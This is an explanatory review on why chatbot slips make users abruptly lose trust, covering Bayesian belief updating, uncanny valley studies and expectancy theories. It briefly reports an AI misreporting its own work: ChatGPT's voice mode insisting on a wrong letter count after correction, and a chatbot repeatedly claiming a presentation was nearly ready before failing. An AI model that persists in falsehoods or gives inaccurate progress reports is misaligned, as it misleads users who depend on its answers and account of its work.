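# Why expectation violations make people suddenly stop trusting conversational AI

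## What are trust, reliance and expectation violation?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Regular users form a view of how far they can depend on a chatbot. Researchers who once studied autopilots and factory controllers now study how that view changes when the chatbot makes a mistake. Often it changes little or not at all, but some users give up on the system after one bad answer.

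*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), a report on the news site Futurism, describes a video in which a content creator known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The chatbot answered three, and it kept giving that answer despite Husk's objections, even after spelling the word aloud with all four e's. Suppose that a listener who had used ChatGPT every day for a year, with good results, heard this exchange and deleted the app. The decision is easy to understand because the mistake is so basic. It is statistically odd, though, because the user has treated one wrong answer after several hundred right ones as conclusive, when it is only weak evidence about how often the chatbot is right.

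Real users report reactions that come close to this. In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, had affected their trust in ChatGPT. Trust had stayed the same for 49%, dropped a little for 20% and dropped a lot for 31%. One respondent had largely gone back to searching with Google. Another, A99 in the published data, apparently did not know about hallucinations until the questionnaire showed an example, and wrote, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether." The survey did not follow anyone over time, so it does not show whether A99 stopped. A99 also had more reason for alarm than a single wrong answer would give, because the example revealed a whole class of errors that ChatGPT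 might already have made in the many texts it had summarised for A99.

### Trust and reliance

Most research on trust in AI takes its definition from one of two works. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people use automated equipment, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about colleagues and managers in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, combines the two definitions. A person weighs their attitude toward the system against the risk they perceive, and this determines whether they are willing to depend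 on it. Someone whose opinion of a chatbot hasn't changed can therefore accept its suggestion for dinner but refuse one for a drug dose.

Defining trust as an attitude is more useful for studying mistakes because it separates what people think from what they do. Trust is then a person's belief that a system will help them reach a goal in a situation where it might fail. Reliance is using the system's answer or letting it do a task. Lee and See point out that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Mayer and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for doing any harm.

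In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and home visits to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. One of them, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and received an invented figure. He was angry, but carried on as before. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he explained. Another chatbot user, a business owner, was promised a presentation for investors. The chatbot reported several times that it was almost ready, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself that night and afterwards went on using chatbots. Someone who observed only that night would have thought she had abandoned the system, though her monthly log-ins would have shown no change. Because the study recruited people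 who used chatbots every day, it could not include anyone who had quit for good after a failure.

Trust can be too high or too low for a given system. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's real capabilities. They add that the match has to hold at the right level of detail. A person whose trust has high "functional specificity" trusts each function of a machine according to how well it works, while a person with low specificity has a single opinion of the whole machine.

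Appropriate reliance is a standard for behavior, met when people use a system where it is right, or better than they are, and don't use it where it is wrong or worse. Following the system when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a user believes exactly that, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated, but if they accept all 100 answers, they accept ten wrong ones. If one of those errors leads them to reject every later answer, they replace a small amount of overreliance with a large amount of underreliance.

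### Expectation violations and slips

An expectation violation is an event that differs noticeably from what a person predicted the system would do, for better or worse. A chatbot violates an expectation when it solves a problem its user thought hopeless, or when it can't count the e's in "seventeen". Being able to predict what someone will do is different from trusting them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is entirely predictable, but nobody trusts them with bad news. Similarly, the medical student expected his chatbot to be unreliable, so the invented figure wasted his time and annoyed him but didn't violate his expectations.

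A slip is a single visible mistake or odd response by a system that has otherwise performed as expected. A program that gets most grammar questions wrong does not slip when it gets the next one wrong. An error that nobody notices cannot lower anyone's trust, however serious it is. Unnoticed errors are probably common. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of respondents could not tell whether hallucinations had ever affected them. The medical student found his false figure only after a long exchange.

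Users tend to notice errors they can check on the spot, such as a miscounted letter. *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), a personal account, describes another from April 2026, when ChatGPT named Eric Adams as the mayor of New York almost four months after Zohran Mamdani had taken office. Elementary errors are therefore heavily over-represented among the chatbot errors that people notice.

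### What "sudden" can mean

A loss of trust can be sudden in the sense that it happens within one exchange rather than over months, as it did for A99. Other respondents in the same survey, who already knew about hallucinations, described a slow decline in trust as they came to question more and more of what ChatGPT told them. Losing trust quickly is not in itself a sign of error, since a person who learns something important should change their mind quickly.

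People also call a loss of trust "sudden" when it is larger than the evidence warrants. This use of the word implies that the person is being irrational, which nobody can show without a standard for how much trust they should have lost.

Finally, "suddenly" may refer to a switch from using the system to not using it. In this case reliance changes suddenly, but trust may hardly have changed. A user who already finds a chatbot barely worth the trouble can stop using it altogether after a small, gradual loss of trust. The opposite also happens, when someone suddenly loses trust in a chatbot but keeps using it because nothing else is as convenient.

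As a technical term, "abrupt loss of trust" covers a disproportionate fall in trust after one event and a switch to no longer using the system, but not a change that is merely fast.

### How far one error should move a belief

Bayesian learning, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives a standard for judging whether a change in trust is proportionate to the evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, applied this standard to 240 people who worked with a simulated AI assistant. The participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items per task. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct solution, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

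The same team set out the benchmark formula in a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). A user starts with a prior belief p that the system will answer correctly, and that belief has a strength S. After the user has seen c successes and f failures, the belief should be

(S·p + c) / (S + c + f).

The strength S acts as a count of remembered answers. A user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 reasons as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one, and adds each new answer to those ten. The table gives the benchmark update for a user who starts at 0.9 and sees one failure.

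| Prior strength S | Imagined record | Belief after one failure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 right, 0.2 wrong | 0.60 | 30 points |
| 10 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.82 | 8 points |
| 40 | 36 right, 4 wrong | 0.88 | 2 points |

A 30-point drop after one error is therefore exactly right for somebody with very little experience behind their opinion, but almost fourteen times too large for somebody with S = 40. For the daily user in the opening example, who had already seen several hundred good answers, the drop should have been a fraction of a point.

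Under the formula, when p = 0.9 and S = 10, a success raises the belief by less than one point, while a failure lowers it by eight. At this level of belief, it takes nine successes to cancel one failure, whatever the value of S. Anyone who expects success learns little from it, so reacting more strongly to errors than to right answers is not in itself a bias.

S is awkward to measure. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who says 90% now and 60% after an error has an S of 2. The participants' responses were coherent enough to use in 440 of the 720 cases (one per person and task). For another 216, the researchers assumed S = 10 and checked whether assuming 5 or 20 made a difference.

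This method only tests whether people react as they said they would. A user with a year of good experience who expects to overreact will report a low S, and the overreaction will then match the benchmark. To show that a fall in trust is disproportionate to the person's experience, S must reflect what that person has actually seen. The formula also treats all failures the same. If a bizarre error carries more information than an ordinary one, a larger fall may be reasonable, as it arguably was for A99.

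Participants in the experiment adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the benchmark. In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of the 7,200 reported beliefs did not change after feedback, and that those that did change followed the benchmark closely on average. Either result could hide a minority who overreact. The experiment also varied how often the assistant was wrong, not how strange its errors were, so it doesn't show how an absurd answer would have affected participants' beliefs.

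### How chatbots differ from older decision aids

Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) observe in *The User-In-Context Framework* that research on trust in automation developed around systems with bounded tasks and outputs that were fairly easy to measure. An autopilot, for example, either holds its course or doesn't. Chatbots take open-ended requests, and some remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, so a person's past experience with a chatbot may not reflect how it behaves now.

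A failing machine often gives some sign of trouble, but a chatbot's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that users trust incorrect outputs because they are presented fluently and confidently. The report also describes performance as "jagged" because systems that excel at complex tasks still make basic errors of fact and logic, and an irrelevant detail in a maths problem can lower their accuracy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a model may answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a prompt that looks nearly the same, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will get the next question right.

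People use one chatbot for all these tasks and carry their opinion of it from one to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants whose belief in the assistant was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next task three to four points higher. The researchers treat a full reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did every task and users could reasonably assume that some of its ability was general. But carrying opinions over does mean that a mistake in counting letters can make people trust the chatbot less on tasks where it is reliable.

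Users may not even know which system made the mistake. In Husk's video, the chatbot had presented itself as running on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode used an older model, which could pass hard questions to stronger models but had not done so in this case. IBM similarly reported that the models that failed a question about a car wash, which went viral in 2026, were typically smaller or had extended "thinking" switched off. One product name can thus cover several models of very different ability. In the benchmark's terms, a year of good written answers may justify only a small S when the same user first tries the voice mode, though few users could know this.

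## Does the uncanny valley explain a sudden loss of trust?

A chatbot that writes like an educated adult but miscounts the letters in a word can seem both human and mechanical. Things that are almost human are said to put people off, an effect known as the uncanny valley. If a mistake triggered this effect, a user who had liked a chatbot for a year might suddenly turn against it. But the idea comes from robotics, and most of the evidence for it concerns faces.

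### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, described the uncanny valley in a 1970 essay, which appeared in authorised English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). He imagined a graph with human likeness on the horizontal axis and *shinwakan*, which translators render as affinity, familiarity or likability, on the vertical axis. An industrial robot is near the origin because it looks nothing like a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is partway up a first hill, and a healthy person is at the top of a second. Affinity drops below zero in the valley between them.

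Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It looks real at first, but becomes uncanny when somebody shakes it, feels a cold, limp grip and realises that it is artificial. Movement can have the same effect. Mori mentions a robot from the time of the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka whose smile turned creepy at half speed. He drew the curve from observations like these, and the essay contains no measurements.

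Mori's uncanny valley curve plots liking against human likeness, so it doesn't show how trust changes over time. Each point is a different object, and the steep drop is a difference in liking between designs. The graph shows only one change over time, with an arrow for a healthy person who dies suddenly and moves from the second peak to the bottom of the valley.

This curve can explain a collapse in trust after a slip only if the slip makes the chatbot seem less human, the chatbot was on the second peak beforehand, and trust falls along with liking. A chatbot that started on the slope of the first hill would lose only a little affinity by seeming more mechanical, and one that started at the bottom of the valley would gain some. Mori gives no way of placing a text chatbot on the human-likeness axis.

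Mori's example of shaking a prosthetic hand is a closer parallel to a sudden loss of trust than his uncanny valley curve, because the person's feelings change within seconds. But that person had thought the hand was real. Someone who opens ChatGPT normally knows from the start that it is a machine, so a mistake can't reveal that.

### Why almost-human things seem eerie

Psychologists have proposed several causes for the effect, which lead to different predictions about a chatbot with no face.

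One proposed cause is a violated expectation. *Robots with Display Screens* explains that a human-like appearance leads people to expect human-like behaviour, and a robot that doesn't behave that way can surprise or frighten them. Burgoon's expectancy violations theory applies similar reasoning to conversations between people. In *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, Diel and Lewis (2022) suggest that eeriness is a warning signal that follows a prediction error, which occurs when something departs from a pattern the viewer knows well. They altered the faces of British and German celebrities by moving the eyes apart and the mouth down in small steps, then asked 66 participants from the two countries to rate them. The faces seemed more uncanny as the distortion grew, and the increase was steeper when participants knew the celebrity.

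If the same holds for language, a small oddity should disturb a regular user, who knows the chatbot's manner well, more than a newcomer. By the Bayesian benchmark, however, one error should tell the regular user less, because they have already seen many good answers. An experienced user may therefore be more disturbed than the error warrants as evidence of the chatbot's reliability. This is the most promising link between the uncanny valley and a sudden loss of trust, but it is an extrapolation from faces, and a user can be disturbed without losing trust.

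Other experiments also favour explanations based on departures from a pattern. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared the predictions of nine classes of theory with 136 people's ratings of ten kinds of image. Two classes each predicted eight of the nine significant effects. One attributes eeriness to changes in how the parts of a familiar thing are arranged. The other attributes it to unusual features, which have a stronger effect when the thing looks more human. Theories that eeriness protects people from threats did almost as well, predicting seven.

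A related explanation is a mismatch between cues, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans for 12 seconds each, and let them press a button to end a viewing early. Some of the robots had clashing features, like Albert Hubo, which has a lifelike head on a plainly mechanical body. Others were hard to tell from people. Both kinds provoked aversion, but those with clashing features provoked more. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, also found support for the mismatch explanation in earlier experiments.

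In a text chatbot, the mismatch would have to be in the words. A reply might express sympathy in a stock phrase, or make a childish counting mistake in expert prose. The mismatch explanation predicts that even first-time users will react, because they can see both cues in the reply. But the counting mistake clashes with the prose only for someone who assumes that anything that writes so well must be able to count, which is an instance of human projection.

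According to a much older idea, people dislike what they can't classify. Moore gave this idea a mathematical form in 2012 with a Bayesian model, which *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect* traces back to research on how people hear vowels. Listeners combine a sound with what they know about vowel categories, which makes two sounds near the centre of a category seem more alike than they are and two sounds near a boundary seem further apart. Moore extended this to things that give off several cues at once. If a robot's skin suggests a human and its movements suggest a machine, the categories distort the two cues by different amounts. This creates a "perceptual tension" at the boundary, which Moore proposes people feel as eeriness. Although the model is Bayesian, it deals with what kind of thing someone is facing, while the benchmark for trust deals with how often that thing is right.

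Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, tested whether category confusion explains the uncanny valley, using 182 faces and 358 participants in four countries. Participants had to sort the faces quickly into robots and humans while software tracked their mouse, and a wavering path was taken as a sign of doubt. The researchers found a clear valley, but it lay closer to the mechanical end of the scale than the point where participants switched from "robot" to "human", so confusion did not account for the dislike. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites further evidence against Moore's model, from experiments in which people responded well to ambiguous images near the human end.

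On the category account, a chatbot causes unease only while the user is unsure what it is. Łukasik and Gut (2025), in *From robots to chatbots*, suggest that a chatbot may seem eerie when it impersonates a person, but not when it discloses what it is. If a customer can't tell whether the agent on a help line is human, an absurd mistake would settle the question, so it should make the customer less uneasy, though hardly more trusting. Mori's prosthetic hand doesn't fit this account either, since it becomes eerie just when people realize it is artificial.

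Gray and Wegner (2012) traced the unease to the impression that a machine can feel. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes Gray and Wegner's experiments. Participants found a robot more unnerving when they could see its human-like face than when they saw only its mechanical parts, and the feelings they attributed to it explained the difference. They also found a computer more unnerving if they had been told it could feel hunger and fear, although it looked the same. Stein and Ohler (2017) similarly found that empathic virtual characters seemed eerier to people who believed an AI controlled them than to people who believed a human did.

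Of these accounts, this one applies most directly to text, because words alone can suggest feelings. In 2022, Google's chatbot LaMDA unsettled many people by likening being switched off to death. But the account concerns machines that seem too alive. Miscounting the letters in "seventeen" doesn't suggest an inner life, so it shouldn't cause this kind of eeriness.

Perceived feeling is probably not the whole explanation even for robots. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, found that people attributed the most feeling to the most human-like robots, which were also the least uncanny. The 730 participants played a trust game with robots they saw only as pictures, then rated the robots' minds. They sent less money to the uncanny robot, and the amounts rose with perceived agency, the capacity to plan and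 act. In a follow-up with 150 people, participants sent more when told that a robot could plan and control itself, whether or not it was also described as able to feel pain. With that description, they no longer treated the two pictured robots differently. A mistake might therefore reduce trust by making a system seem less capable, without making it seem eerie.

### From eeriness to trust

The best-known evidence that eeriness affects trust comes from *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2016). The researchers collected photographs of 80 real robots' faces, from the plainly mechanical to the almost human, and found that liking followed an uncanny valley. Participants then played an investment game with the robots. According to an Atlas of Science summary, *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"*, they received imaginary money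 for each face and chose how much to send to the robot. The experimenter would triple that sum, and the robot would decide how much to return. Participants who did well could expect a real bonus.

Robots in the valley received less money, though the drop was smaller than the drop in how much people liked them. Mathur and Reichling conclude only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour.

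The game measured first impressions of a stranger's goodwill. The robots had not performed any task, so they had made no mistakes. In terms of the benchmark, the experiment is evidence about the prior belief p, before any success or failure, not about how far p falls afterwards. If anything, an eerie appearance that lowers p should make a later failure less surprising.

Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) systematically reviewed research on eeriness and trust in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* They selected 53 studies from 311 records. Of these, 25 used robots, 21 used virtual characters, and only two used chatbots. Another two used voices alone, and the remaining three asked about people's past experience with AI systems. In 42 of the studies, participants judged pictures, videos or transcripts without interacting with the agent.

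Of the 53 studies, 41 tested whether eeriness affected trust. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that was indirect or held only under certain conditions, and ten found none. Ten studies belong to both of the first two groups, so the counts add up to more than 41.

| What the studies measured | Tested the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
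| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Related judgments, such as competence | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as willingness to interact again | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 41 | 17 | 24 | 10 |

Direct effects were most common when researchers asked about trust itself, and much rarer when they asked about competence or future use. One possible reason is that people asked whether they trust a creepy face are partly reporting that they dislike it. The totals also somewhat overstate support for the hypothesis, because Alipour and colleagues accepted the original researchers' interpretations of their results. Seven of the 12 studies that did not test the link had failed to produce an uncanny valley.

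Forty-six of the 53 studies in the review relied entirely on what participants said. Seven observed behaviour, but five used pictures or hypothetical situations. In the other two, people played a game with a real robot, but the researchers measured how competent people thought it was. No study measured trust through behaviour in a real interaction, which is where a user might abandon a chatbot.

Several experiments cast doubt on a general uncanny valley effect on trust. Tu and colleagues (2020) showed robot faces to 255 people and found a dip in trustworthiness among younger and middle-aged adults, but none among those over 60. Jung and colleagues (2021) found a weaker dip when they presented the same robots as tutors rather than hotel clerks. Dai and MacDorman (2021) had 441 people consult a virtual doctor. The 3D-animated versions seemed eerier than the cartoon or the real actor, but participants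 were no less willing to follow their advice, whereas the doctor's bedside manner did affect willingness.

An experiment by Stein and colleagues (2020) comes closer to the case of a fluent chatbot that makes elementary mistakes. They showed 134 people an agent with either a human-like body or a text interface, and described it as either a simple algorithm or a complex AI. Participants found the human-like body with the simple algorithm the eeriest, but they were just as willing to interact with it again as with the other versions.

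The timing of the uncanny valley effect also doesn't fit a sudden loss of trust. In one of the few studies with real interaction, Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano (2019) had 48 people play a guessing game with a robot whose face was designed to look uncanny. People's discomfort was greatest when they first saw the robot and fell once it had introduced itself, and they rated it as more competent after the interaction. This kind of eeriness wears off after a first meeting, whereas a user who deletes a chatbot after a year of good answers has lost trust much later.

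Alipour and colleagues do suggest one way in which eeriness could matter later on. Several studies, including Dai and MacDorman's, indicate that people overlook an agent's eeriness as long as they consider it competent. If so, an error that destroyed the impression of competence might make the eeriness matter again, and trust would fall by more than the error alone would justify. Testing this would require a slightly eerie agent that then makes a mistake, and none of the experiments described here included one.

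### Eeriness in text and voice

The uncanny valley is harder to find when an AI has no face. Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, asked people to rate voices, including synthetic ones, and found a linear relationship with no dip: the more human a voice sounded, the less eerie it seemed. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) cites an experiment with chatbots in which a complex animated avatar caused more negative feelings than plain text. Without a face, people seem to feel much less discomfort.

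Some researchers have nevertheless reported an uncanny valley in text. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants read social media replies, judged whether a bot or a human had written each one, and rated how comfortable they felt with it. They were much less comfortable with the replies they attributed to bots, but a simple dislike of bots would produce the same result. Comparing two groups of replies can't reveal an uncanny valley, which requires at least three levels of human likeness, with comfort lowest somewhere between the ends.

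In *When AI feels more human* (2026), an interview study of people who used ChatGPT in Turkish, participants reported 41 times that its responses felt disturbingly robotic. One laughed at its assurances that it understood and wanted to help, and still felt "the coldness of those words". The researchers compare this reaction to the uncanny valley but do not claim the two are the same. Participants were also complaining about ChatGPT's general tone in ordinary replies, not about a particular mistake.

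In the most relevant experiment, Jang and colleagues recruited Korean university students in late 2025 and analysed the responses of 193 who had a short conversation with Cure, a scripted chatbot that presented itself as an AI counsellor. Cure's profile picture was either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless device. Cure gave only factual information in one version of the script, retold a painful experience that someone else had confided to it in another, and described the experience and the hurt feelings as its own in a third.

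When Cure had a faceless picture, students felt closest to the version that retold someone else's story. Intimacy averaged 3.25 on a seven-point scale for the factual version, 4.21 for the retold story and 3.45 for the version with feelings of its own. When Cure had a photograph, intimacy rose across the same three versions, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. Trust, measured as confidence in Cure's ability as a counsellor, followed a similar but weaker pattern. For the faceless Cure, trust averaged 4.12, 4.37 and 3.60, and no two of those averages differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

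Students did not find the emotional version inappropriate, so inappropriateness is unlikely to explain the drop. Jang and colleagues argue that something that looks like a machine violates expectations when it claims deep feelings, whereas the same words seem natural next to a human face. This fits both the violation and the mind-perception accounts. But the study falls short of showing a valley, because the ratings rise and fall but never recover, and the researchers did not measure eeriness. They also excluded 21 people from the group at the peak of the curve, which saw the faceless picture and the retold story, because many responses had arrived in a burst and looked unlike the rest.

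Cure also never made a mistake, and it always had a picture, whereas many people use chatbots without one. The experiment compared different people who met different versions, so it could not show anyone's trust falling during a conversation. It suggests that wording can unsettle people when it clashes with what they take the speaker to be, but it doesn't show whether wording alone can produce a valley in trust. To show that, an experiment would have to vary how human a chatbot's text sounds over several levels, with no picture and equally accurate answers. It would also have to find that people rely least on the versions that sound nearly but not quite human.

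The part of the uncanny valley that carries over from robots to chatbots is the reaction to a broken pattern, which doesn't depend on a face or on doubt about what the speaker is. On this reading, the listener who deletes ChatGPT after the "seventeen" exchange is reacting to how much that answer differed from the hundreds before it. The chatbot's resemblance to a person matters mainly because it helped set the expectation.

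## How do expectations set before a conversation shape the reaction to a slip?

The same wrong answer can end one user's trust in a chatbot but barely affect another's, because the two users expected different things. The medical student, for example, was barely affected because he had never trusted his chatbot. Two older theories, one from communication research and one from marketing, describe how prior expectations shape these reactions. Researchers have tested this effect on chatbots, and the most useful tests change what people expect while keeping the chatbot's behaviour the same.

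### Burgoon's expectancy violations theory

Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, began developing expectancy violations theory in the late 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands closer than expected. She later extended it to other behaviour, including speech.

An expectancy is what a person predicts a partner will do, given who the partner is, how the two are related and where they are. A First Look, a companion site to a communication textbook, stresses that an expectancy is a prediction, not a wish. For example, a user can expect a chatbot to be unreliable without wanting it to be.

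When a conversation partner does something noticeably outside the range a person expects, the person becomes more alert and shifts their attention from the message to whoever sent it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about train times and gets an absurd reply starts thinking about the chatbot instead of the trains.

The person then judges the surprise as good or bad. If its meaning is unclear, they rely on their opinion of the partner. Burgoon calls the partner's perceived value "communicator reward valence", which covers everything the partner offers now and might give or withhold later. People tend to read an odd remark charitably from someone they like or need. A First Look adds that, in Burgoon's view, the act itself usually matters more than the partner's value, unless that value is extreme.

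The partner's value also affects what people do next. People tend to compensate after a bad surprise from a partner they value, as when an employee asks a sullen boss whether everything is all right, but they tend to respond in kind to a partner they dislike. After a silly answer from a chatbot, a user who saves hours every week with it might rephrase the question, while a user who never much liked it might close the window. Burgoon did not develop the theory for machines, so the chatbot example is an extrapolation.

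The theory predicts that, other things being equal, a pleasant surprise makes the best impression, followed by good behaviour that people expected, bad behaviour that they expected and, last, an unpleasant surprise (Lew and Walther, 2022, *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*). A user who assumes that a chatbot can't read handwriting, and then watches it transcribe a doctor's letter, should be more impressed than one who expected it to succeed.

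### Oliver's expectation-disconfirmation theory

Richard Oliver set out expectation-disconfirmation theory in 1977 and 1980 to explain how satisfied customers are with what they buy. In the theory, customers compare how well a product seems to perform with how well they expected it to. They are pleased if it does better and disappointed if it does worse. The theory has no stage of arousal, and its predictions don't depend on whether the customer likes the seller.

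High expectations have two opposite effects in this theory. They raise the standard that the product has to meet, but they also make its performance look better. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Oliver's own, shows how the two combine. Let A be the actual performance, E the expected performance and k, between 0 and 1, the extent to which expectations colour what people see. Perceived performance is then

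P = (1 − k)·A + k·E,

and the gap that determines satisfaction is

P − E = (1 − k)·(A − E).

Suppose a user expects 9 out of 10 and gets an answer worth 5. If k is 0.25, the gap is −3, but if k is 0.75, it is only −1. High expectations therefore do the most damage when the quality of an answer is obvious. A wrong letter count, for example, leaves much less room for interpretation than a vague summary of a contract.

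Oliver's theory is about satisfaction, which is different from trust. A user can be dissatisfied with a slow answer and still believe it.

### A stricter test than the size of the fall

Both theories predict that people will lose more trust in a chatbot after a slip if they expected a lot of it. The Bayesian benchmark predicts the same without assuming any special psychology. After one failure, the benchmark belief falls by p / (S + 1), where p is the prior belief, so a higher prior falls further. With S = 10, a belief that starts at 0.9 drops about eight points, and one that starts at 0.6 drops about five.

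But the first user still ends up with more trust, 0.82 against 0.55. On the benchmark, when two people with equally strong prior beliefs see the same performance, the one who started with more trust always ends with more. A better test of the two theories is therefore whether people who expected more of a chatbot end up thinking *less* of it than people who expected little.

Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024) found such a reversal in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*. They varied whether an emotional support chatbot was labeled an expert and whether its replies were generic or responded to what the person had said. Responsive replies improved ratings regardless of the label. When the replies were generic, participants rated the "expert" lower than the non-expert and felt less emotionally validated by it.

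A reversal can also occur when the chatbot performs well. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which 260 people worked with what they thought was an AI agent but was actually a hidden person. The researchers described the agent with different metaphors, such as a toddler or an experienced butler, but did not change how it behaved. People rated the agent better on usability and on their desire to use it and cooperate with it when the metaphor suggested low competence.

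Neither result proves that people were irrational. When a bot labeled "expert" gives stock replies, its failure shows that its maker's descriptions are unreliable, which is a good reason to trust it less. Also, only estimates of how often a chatbot is right can be compared directly with the benchmark, and ratings of a conversation don't measure that.

Other experiments support the theory only in part. Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to Communication with and Judgments about Embodied Agents*, had people make decisions with computer characters. Characters that surprised people pleasantly did better than any other partner, human or computer, on "task attractiveness" (how appealing someone is as a work partner). This fits the theory's account of sudden gains. But unpleasant surprises did no more harm than bad behaviour that people had expected,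 which counts against the theory's account of sudden losses.

Lew and Walther's own results were even less favourable. In a pilot survey of 97 people, they confirmed that Americans expected chatbots to reply faster than human sales staff but to tailor their replies less. Under Burgoon's theory, an attentive chatbot should impress people more than an equally attentive human, and a slow chatbot should annoy them more than a slow human. The researchers showed 258 people a simulated chat between a customer and a shoe shop's representative, described as either a chatbot or a human. The representative took 8 or 40 seconds to reply and referred either more closely or less closely to what the customer had said.

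Representatives who were both quick and attentive scored 5.13 out of 7 for competence, while the other combinations scored between 3.92 and 4.13. Whether people thought they were watching a human or a chatbot made no difference to these ratings. People found the humans more likeable regardless of how they behaved. However, the test was mild. Participants watched someone else's chat, and they rated the attentive version only slightly more responsive than the other, at 4.96 against 4.42. Eight seconds may also seem slow for a chatbot. None of the representatives said anything absurd, so the experiment is more relevant to ordinary differences in service than to slips.

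Studies of outright errors show that people experience them as violations of their expectations. Abbas, Junaid and Smerat published one such study in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* in August 2026, and Nordqvist (2026) describes it in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. After interviewing 25 shoppers, the researchers gave 590 people in 15 European countries a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information. The average score for expectation violation was 4.48 with the false recommendation and 2.18 with the accurate one.

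People who felt a stronger violation reported more checking and scepticism, much as Burgoon's account of shifting attention would suggest. They also rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust more, and those who adjusted it more were less inclined to use the assistant again or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for this adjustment, the error had no significant further effect on people's intentions. *AI hallucinations in tourism* reports a similar chain of effects in an experiment with 1,004 people. Invented details made a travel itinerary seem less accurate, then less useful and trustworthy, and so less worth following.

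In both studies, the wrong answer was also the unexpected one, so the effect of surprise can't be separated from the effect of the error. Also, the links after the first step are correlations between people's answers to different questions, and someone in a sceptical mood might give low scores on all of them.

### Does a slip cost more after a run of successes?

Expectations also form during a conversation. If each good answer raises them, a slip should hurt more when it comes late.

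*Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) tested this with 257 people in the UK, who each used a fictitious bank's chatbot for three tasks. The chatbot, which was not a language model, recognised requests and gave scripted replies. Half the participants had sensitive tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and half had routine ones, such as asking about interest rates. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or not at all. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the person to rephrase it and finally said it couldn't help.

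Participants rated their overall trust once, at the end, on a seven-point scale. After each task, they rated how pleasant they felt on a nine-point scale. The table gives the averages.

| When the chatbot failed | Final trust, sensitive tasks | Final trust, routine tasks | Pleasantness just after the failure, sensitive tasks | Pleasantness just after the failure, routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
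| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 | – | – |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

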